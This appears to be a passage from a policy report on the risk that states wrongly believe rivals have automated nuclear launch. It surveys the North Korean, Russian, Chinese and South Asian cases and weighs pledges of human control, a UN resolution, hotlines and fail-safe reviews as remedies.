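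The law is partly a response to South Korean plans. Under "Kill Chain", South Korea would use precision weapons against North Korean missiles, if necessary before they could be launched. Under "Korea Massive Punishment and Retaliation", it would attack North Korea's leadership. American and South Korean forces have simulated such attacks in joint exercises. Kim cited Kill Chain in 2022 as a sign that the situation was getting worse, according to that year's news report *New North Korea law outlines nuclear arms use, including preemptive strikes*. He apparently wants to convince his enemies that killing him would not protect them from a nuclear attack.

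If South Korea believes Kim Jong Un's threat of automatic nuclear retaliation, it might give up on striking the leadership, or it might decide that any such strike must destroy the missiles at the same time. The second choice would make an attack larger and give South Korea a reason to start early, before the North had dispersed its launchers. North Korea would see the preparations, move its launchers and perhaps delegate authority to launch. North Korea's nuclear law requires only that an attack put the command system "in danger", so an officer in a remote area who lost radio contact would have to decide whether the cause was jamming, a broken transmitter or such an attack.

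South Korea could broadcast appeals to North Korean officers, offering them safety if they refused to fire. If South Korea wrongly thought a computer was in charge, it would see no point in trying and might bomb the launchers instead.

Han (2026), in *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine*, gives an estimate of 60 to 100 North Korean nuclear weapons and describes simulated nuclear strikes on South Korean airbases, ports and command posts. The two Koreas have few ways to clear up a misunderstanding, since the North has abolished most of the bodies that dealt with the South and its constitution now defines the South as a foreign country.

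### Medvedev, Trump and Dead Hand

In a recent exchange between the United States and Russia, an official mentioned an automated launch system and the other side announced a military move the next day. The exchange began on 28 July 2025, when Dmitry Medvedev, the former Russian president who is now deputy chairman of its Security Council, criticized President Donald Trump's deadline for ending the war in Ukraine. Novaya Gazeta Europe (2025) quotes his warning that each new ultimatum was "a threat and a step towards war" with the United States.

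On 31 July, Trump called Medvedev a failed former president and told him to watch his words. Medvedev replied on Telegram that Trump should remember "how dangerous the fabled 'Dead Hand' can be". He was referring to the Soviet Perimeter system, which DW (2025) described as semi-automated. On 1 August, Trump announced he had ordered two nuclear submarines "to be positioned in the appropriate regions" in case Medvedev's "foolish and inflammatory statements" were more than words.

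The public evidence suggests that Trump gave the order because of nuclear rhetoric in general, not automation. His post did not mention Dead Hand. In an interview reported in 99.7 WTN's *Trump to Newsmax*, he explained that his "eyes light up" when someone mentions the word "nuclear". Novaya Gazeta Europe connects the order to the earlier remark about a step towards war. Nothing in these accounts suggests that Trump thought Russia had switched Perimeter on or removed its crew.

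The order may not have changed much. bne IntelliNews' *Trump orders nuclear submarine deployment amid escalating dispute with Russia's Medvedev* reports that Trump did not say whether the submarines carried nuclear weapons or were only nuclear-powered, or where they were going. The episode is good evidence that an official can use Dead Hand as a threat, but it does not show how Washington would respond to intelligence that the system was running without people.

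### China's move towards launch on warning

China has been building what the Pentagon calls an early warning counterstrike capability. The Pentagon's December 2025 report describes this as "similar to launch on warning", as quoted in California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China's Military*. The report concludes that China has probably loaded more than 100 missile silos for this purpose. It estimates that China's stockpile was in the low 600s of warheads in 2024 and is on course to exceed 1,000 by 2030, according to Breaking Defense (2025).

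China's infrared satellites can reportedly detect an incoming ICBM within 90 seconds. The Heritage Foundation also cites a December 2024 drill in which China launched several ICBMs in quick succession from a training centre, as it would have to in a counterstrike.

Fast sensors and loaded silos show that China wants to be able to launch quickly, but not whether a person or a machine would give the order. Suppose the alert reaches Chinese leaders four minutes after an American ICBM launch, and China's missiles need ten minutes to get away after an order. If the American missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, the leaders would have about 16 minutes to decide, more than Blair estimates an American president would have. A submarine-launched missile that took 15 minutes would leave them one minute. An American planner who thought mainly about submarines might therefore suspect that China needed a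 machine to give the order, although China could also accept losing some silos and retaliate with what survived.

Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, explains that the nuclear section of the Pentagon's latest report is shorter than in past years because the report now concentrates on new information. The absence of something from the report is therefore poor evidence that China hasn't done it.

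China officially keeps its policy of no first use. Sood thinks its fear of a disarming strike is sharper because the United States has never accepted that the two countries are vulnerable to each other. Chinese experts have written that American AI that finds mobile missiles would add to that fear.

India is watching the same build-up, but its own rivalry with China is calmer. Both countries have promised not to use nuclear weapons first, and Sood notes that neither has made nuclear threats since their 2020 border clash. Sethi's contributors also consider this rivalry more stable than India's with Pakistan, though Sethi tried several times to recruit Chinese authors and failed.

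### Which rivalries combine the most risks

| | India and Pakistan | North Korea against South Korea and the US | US and China | US and Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile flight time | A few minutes | Minutes to Seoul, about half an hour to the US | About half an hour, less from submarines | About half an hour, less from submarines |
| Quality of warning | Little public evidence, and little time to use it | Strong for the US, probably weak for North Korea | Strong for the US, improving for China | Satellites and radars on both sides |
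| Confidence in second strike | Disputed, weaker in Pakistan | Low in North Korea | High in the US, growing in China | High on both sides |
| Weapons for both conventional and nuclear use | Yes | Yes | Yes, especially Chinese missiles | Yes |
| Crises | Six since 1998, the last with missile strikes | Frequent threats, fewer clashes | Occasional, mainly over Taiwan and nearby seas | Mostly indirect, over Ukraine |
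| Contact | A working military hotline, little political dialogue | Very little | Limited | Long-established channels |

India and Pakistan have the most risk factors, followed closely by the Korean Peninsula and then by the United States and China. The United States and Russia have the most time to decide and the most secure forces, so a mistaken belief would be least likely to push either into a hasty decision.

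India and Pakistan rank first here mainly because they fight more often, and each conflict is another chance for a false belief to matter. This order could easily change. Giving more weight to contact, or to a leader's fear of being killed, would put Korea first. Ranking by where the belief is most likely to arise would do the same, since only North Korea has written the word "automatically" into its nuclear law.

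Ranking the rivalries by possible damage would give a different order again. The United States and Russia have about 8,000 warheads between them, more than 20 times as many as India and Pakistan, so the expected harm from a war between them could be greater even if that war were much less likely. The evidence is also thinnest for the rivalries at the top of the list, those in South Asia and on the Korean Peninsula. India and Pakistan publish little about their warning systems, North Korea publishes almost nothing, and many of those who assess the danger in South Asia come from India or Pakistan.

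## Ways to correct the belief and limit its effects

Governments can act at several points on the path from ambiguous evidence to war. Pledges, laws and visits might give a worried rival better evidence, so it does not assume the worst. A rival with secure forces and more time to decide is less likely to change its posture, even if it still believes the other side has automated its launch system. Governments can use hotlines to explain a change of posture after it has happened. So far, most diplomacy has focused on pledges.

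### What governments have promised

The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, lists pledges from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, but none from Israel or North Korea.

| State | Main statement | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | May 2026: a human in the loop for "informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use | The launch, and the information behind it |
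| Britain and France | August 2022, with the US: human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | The launch, and the information behind it |
| China | November 2024, with the US: human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision |
| Russia | May 2026: human involvement and judgement play "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | Unclear |
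| India | February 2026: decisions on nuclear weapons "will remain under human control" | The decision |
| Pakistan | Supports human control over decisions on nuclear use, and in 2024 endorsed wording like that of Britain and France | The launch, and the information behind it |

None of these statements bans AI from nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Even under the broadest wording, software could detect missiles, judge how credible the alarm is and rank the possible responses, as long as a person takes part. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) reports that the head of US Strategic Command told Congress in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission. Two months later, the Trump administration repeated the pledge to keep a human in the loop. The two statements are consistent, but a rival that heard only the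 first might doubt that a human remains in the loop.

The November 2024 joint statement by presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping is narrower. Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control in Biden's White House, told ChinaTalk that he "wouldn't call it an agreement", because the two governments had only put the same sentence in their separate accounts of a meeting. Chris McGuire, another former official, said that a human must make the first decision to use nuclear weapons, but that AI might make some of the later ones once a nuclear war had started. A rival worried about automated retaliation would want to know whether the 2024 sentence also covers those later decisions.

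The American "dead hand" that Lowther and McGiffin proposed shows how much the wording of a commitment to human control matters. Its supporters could argue that it kept the decision under human control, as the Biden-Xi statement requires, because the president would have chosen its responses in advance. They would find it harder to reconcile the system with section 1638 of the US defence authorization act for fiscal year 2025, under which AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution" of the president's decisions. But section 1638 is a statement of policy, and that principle does not cover how the president learns of an attack.

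Russia's statement could describe almost any arrangement short of full automation, including one in which leaders switch on Perimeter and a bunker crew decides whether to fire. In 2024 Russia also objected to putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, because international law does not define them clearly.

*Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, concludes that governments have found it fairly easy to say they reject automated nuclear launch but have not formally committed to ruling it out. As of July 2026, the Arms Control Association knew of no active talks between the major nuclear powers on how to put that principle into practice.

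### The United Nations vote

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command systems, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The resolution "demands" that humans keep control and oversight of these systems. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that the systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons", and asks them to report voluntarily to relevant forums on how they carry out those policies, "without prejudice to national security".

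The last request matters most here, because a rival would learn more from a description of how a state keeps people in charge than from another promise to do so. But the resolution is not binding, and Mexico, which proposed it, told delegates that the text created no new mechanism or process, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025).

The Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) reports that no nuclear-armed state voted in favour. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, and China, India and Pakistan abstained.

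In France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), the three Western powers said the text did not "sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI, and in the same paragraph they repeated their commitment to human control. Russia considered it premature for the Assembly to discuss the subject before the nuclear powers had discussed it among themselves. China reasoned similarly to the other nuclear powers, according to Mennesson and Harjani. Pakistan argued that the resolution ignored risks outside NC3 and differences in how states manage these systems and what they disclose about them.

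These reasons suggest that the nuclear powers were protecting their secrecy and their freedom to use AI in warning and decision support. The votes are poor evidence that any of them wants automated launch, though a suspicious planner could add the votes to the other ambiguous signs. The resolution put the subject on the Assembly's agenda again for autumn 2026, but it is unclear whether that session has produced a second text.

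### The 2026 treaty review and talks with China

Members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) review it every five years. The 2026 conference ended in May without an agreed outcome, for the third time in a row. According to Kimball, the five nuclear powers in the treaty had removed any promise to begin disarmament negotiations, and the final draft only called on them to engage in "constructive dialogue". The conference was still useful because the American and Russian governments prepared national reports for it, which contain their statements in the table. Russia's was its clearest public statement on the subject so far.

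Talks between Washington and Beijing have done less to correct the belief. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. Later that month, US officials met Russian and Chinese delegations in Geneva, as TRT World's *US holds high-level nuclear talks with Russia and China in Geneva* reported. China rejected three-way arms control talks as unfair while its arsenal was so much smaller. In May, President Donald Trump said he had raised the idea of a cap on warheads with Xi and received a very positive response, according to the Associated Press' *Trump raised a potential nuclear deal between the U.S., Russia and China* (2026). Beijing would not learn from such a cap whether a person has to approve an American launch.

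Perry World House is more hopeful about agreements on AI than about agreements on warheads. It argues that militaries absorb new technology slowly enough for an agreement to stay relevant for years. Companies develop much of the technology, so some of the standards for testing it are already public, and governments could refer to them without revealing a secret programme.

### What an unverifiable pledge is worth

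The case against pledges is that a state hiding an automated system would make the same pledges, so a rival should ignore them. Leaders can also abandon a policy quickly, and Kimball calls national policies and executive orders "changeable" and inadequate.

The argument for pledges of human control is that they give a government more reasons not to automate nuclear launch. Once it has made the promise, its officials have to lie to legislators and allies if they build the system anyway. Engineers and officers who object can point to the promise when they refuse to cooperate or leak the story. A rival that discovered the deception would have grounds to distrust the government on other matters. These reasons are strongest in a country with a free press and an independent legislature, so an American pledge is somewhat more believable than a Russian or Chinese one.

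Both sides have a point, and invented figures can show how much a pledge might change a planner's estimate. Suppose the planner thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that the rival has automated nuclear launch. A state that had kept people in charge would make the pledge 90 per cent of the time, and a state that had automated would make it 60 per cent of the time. The pledge should then lower the planner's estimate to 18 per cent. If the consequences of lying were serious enough that only 20 per cent of automated states would make the pledge, the estimate would fall to 7 per cent.

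A planner who prepares for any chance above 1 per cent would ignore the pledge. But a planner who also considers the danger of provoking the rival might prepare only if the chance was above 20 per cent, and would then leave the missiles in their garrisons when it fell from 25 to 18 per cent.

Refusing to make the pledge would be stronger evidence. On the first set of figures, a refusal raises the estimate from 25 to 57 per cent, because few states with nothing to hide would refuse. Pledges are therefore worth seeking even if nobody fully trusts them, and governments should explain their reasons when they vote against a text on human control, as the Western powers did. But North Korea wants its enemies to believe that retaliation would be automatic, so its silence is weak evidence about its equipment.

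### Evidence that does not require the code

Arms control usually limits weapons, and inspectors check the limits. Fujimoto and Benz describe another Cold War tool, confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through transparency and cooperation. A state could use such measures to show a rival how people make its nuclear launch decisions, without revealing any software.

A government could publish a timetable like Blair's, listing what each person must do between the alarm and the launch. The description would be easy to fake, but it would give a rival's intelligence services something to check. If officers do assess every alarm, they have to train for it, work shifts and be able to reach the leader at any hour, which leaves traces in rosters, exercises and communications. Those traces would show that a human procedure exists, but could not rule out an automatic mode that leaders switch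 on in a crisis.

Visits and joint exercises would have the same limit. At the end of 1999, Russian and American officers watched missile-warning data together at an air base in Colorado, in case the change of date confused their computers. Officers today could watch a simulated attack pass through a warning centre and see that nothing happened until someone acted. The visitors would also get to know the people and the routine, which could help them judge whether an alert made sense in a later crisis.

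Kimball proposes that governments keep AI for early warning physically disconnected from launch authority. This would do more than a policy requiring officers to approve each launch, because without a link, a software error in the warning system cannot launch anything by itself. A physical gap is also somewhat easier to demonstrate than the behaviour of a program, although a visitor could not rule out a hidden cable or a connection elsewhere. Kimball also wants nuclear-armed states to report regularly to a group of government experts on how they use AI in nuclear command.

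Intelligence could provide the most convincing evidence, because the suspected state does not choose what it reveals. But a government that learned its rival still required a human decision to launch would struggle to share this with a nervous ally, since doing so might expose the source.

Domestic law could make pledges more credible if it went further than section 1638. Congress could ban spending on any connection that allows warning data to trigger a launch, and require officials to certify each year that none exists. A foreign government could not read the classified evidence behind the certificate, but it would know that officials risked prosecution if they signed a false one. Such a law would do little to reassure anyone if the leader controlled the courts and legislature.

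States could also agree to penalize leaders who falsely claim to have automated nuclear launch. Governments could treat any public claim of automated launch as a nuclear threat and respond with sanctions or diplomatic isolation, without finding out whether it was true. That would discourage bluffs like Khrushchev's, although a leader who was already isolated or losing a war would have less to fear. False denials would be harder to punish, because states would first have to find the hidden system.

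### When openness makes things worse

A state that convinces its rival that a person has to approve every launch may also show the rival whom to kill to prevent one. If only one leader can give the order, and a published timetable shows that reaching that leader takes several minutes, an attacker knows how fast a strike on the capital would have to be. Details about sensors and communications could help an attacker disable them.

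This problem is common in arms control. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, argues that an agreement needs enough monitoring to expose cheating, but that one side may learn from the same monitoring how to attack the other. States with the least secure forces therefore have the most to lose from openness, and they are also the most likely to arouse suspicion.

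Reassurance could also weaken deterrence. Pakistan keeps its nuclear threshold vague so that India cannot be sure which actions would provoke a nuclear response. If Pakistan proved that its leaders would have time to reconsider, India might think it could strike harder. A state can reduce this danger by revealing that people decide whether to launch while keeping secret where they are, who would replace them and how their orders would reach the missiles. The rival would need to believe both that no machine will launch by mistake and that killing the leader will not prevent retaliation.

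### Forces that can wait

Some measures would help even if no pledge were believed. A state that has submarines at sea, well-hidden mobile missiles and backup command posts can keep its alert level unchanged even if it believes its rival has automated nuclear launch. These measures act on the third step in the path to war, the change of posture.

Forces that can survive a first strike, such as submarines and mobile missiles, are slow and expensive to build, and some have risks of their own. Pakistan could not build a submarine force in time for its next crisis with India. Submarine crews that might lose contact with the capital may need authority to launch under stated conditions, and mobile missiles leaving their garrisons look like preparations for an attack. A rival can help by not threatening these forces. If the United States limited its efforts to track Chinese mobile missiles, China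 would have less reason to rely on a fast launch, but the United States would give up a way to limit damage in a war.

Governments can lengthen decision time more easily, because they can begin by changing their plans. Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to move away from postures that call for prompt retaliation. A government could, for example, rule out launching on a satellite warning alone and rehearse waiting through the first explosions before responding. If radar then detected nothing, even a state that believed its rival had automated nuclear launch could dismiss most alarms.

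AI might also lengthen decision time. ChinaTalk's guests thought it could detect attacks sooner and combine intelligence faster, leaving the president more of the half-hour to think. The benefit depends on whether leaders use the extra minutes to check the alarm or to plan for a faster launch.

Neighbouring countries have less to gain from waiting for a second sensor, since the first missiles might land before that sensor detected them. India and Pakistan would gain more from storing warheads separately from missiles, which puts hours or days between an alarm and a launch. India would have to give up some of the readiness it has recently acquired, and each side would worry that the other had secretly kept a few missiles loaded.

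### Hotlines and advance notice

Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly messages travelled between them. Under a 1971 agreement, each must notify the other immediately if its warning systems detect unidentified objects or signs of interference that could create a risk of nuclear war. Since 1988 they have promised at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile tests.

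A hotline is more useful at the fourth step, when one side sees an alert but does not know why it is happening. A caller can say that the bombers took off because of a computer fault and will land within the hour. The other side can use its own satellites to check that they land, which makes the claim more convincing than a general assurance of peaceful intentions. A hotline cannot prove that a launch system needs human approval.

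Communication in a crisis also depends on the other side answering. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence ministry declined a call from the US defence secretary. Officers who talk regularly about minor incidents may find it easier to talk during a serious one. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz suggests an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. States in the new agreement would share information about military systems that use machine learning. If an uncrewed ship opened fire by mistake, the state that owned it would have an established way to explain the error before a rival concluded that machines also controlled that state's nuclear weapons.

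India and Pakistan agreed in 2005 to notify each other before testing ballistic missiles. The agreement does not cover cruise missiles, the type that India accidentally fired into Pakistan in 2022. Extending it to cover them would be a modest step, but notice of tests would not help with an accidental launch. The two countries would also need to promise to call each other immediately after one, on a hotline that the right officials answer even at night.

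### Leaving warning systems alone

A promise not to attack early-warning satellites and radars would address one of the most dangerous responses to the belief, which is to try to cut off the supposed automated system's data. The promise would also help if humans control the launch, because officers who lose their warning data are more likely to fear that an attack has begun.

Two agreements are partial precedents. New START barred the United States and Russia from interfering with each other's satellites and other technical means of checking compliance, but that promise lapsed with the treaty. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and have exchanged lists of them every January since 1992, even in years of crisis. The lists cover facilities such as reactors and enrichment plants. Adding a few warning radars to the lists would use a procedure both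 governments already follow.

An agreement not to interfere with warning systems would be hardest to extend to radars that also guide air defences. An air force that spared these radars would have to accept losses, so governments might agree to protect only satellites and radars used mainly for missile warning. They would also have to decide what counts as interference. If spies break into a warning network to learn whether it is connected to the missiles, its owner cannot easily tell whether they intend to disable it. The agreement would therefore have to ban such intrusions, even though they are one way a worried state might learn that its rival's launch system is not automated.

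Countries outside the agreement could still attack. In May 2024 a Ukrainian drone struck an early-warning radar at Armavir in southern Russia, and American officials told Ukraine they were concerned. An agreement between the United States and Russia would not have bound Ukraine, and Russian officers might still have wondered who chose the target.

### Checking one's own system

A fail-safe review is a broad, independent examination of how a state's nuclear weapons might be used by accident, through a misunderstanding or without authorization. The United States conducted one in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered another in 2021. A government can conduct such a review without a treaty or a rival's cooperation, and it can keep the results secret.

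NTI argues that every nuclear-armed state now needs a review that takes AI into account, because earlier reviews may have assumed that systems would behave as designed, that engineers could test them adequately and that human judgement would remain central. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* proposes a more specific process for the United States to assess the hazards, including officers' tendency to trust the computer too much.

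The main value of a secret review is in preventing reactions that could confirm a rival's fears, since the review would not change what the rival believes. Reviewers could look for alerts that start too easily, like the instruction that had American bomber crews starting their engines in June 1980 at any indication of attack. They could ask whether officers have time to question an AI assessment and how rejecting one affects their careers. They could also trace every connection between warning computers and launch equipment, since several offices may each have automated one step without anyone checking what the steps do together. Without this check, a leader could sincerely but wrongly promise a rival that people control every launch.
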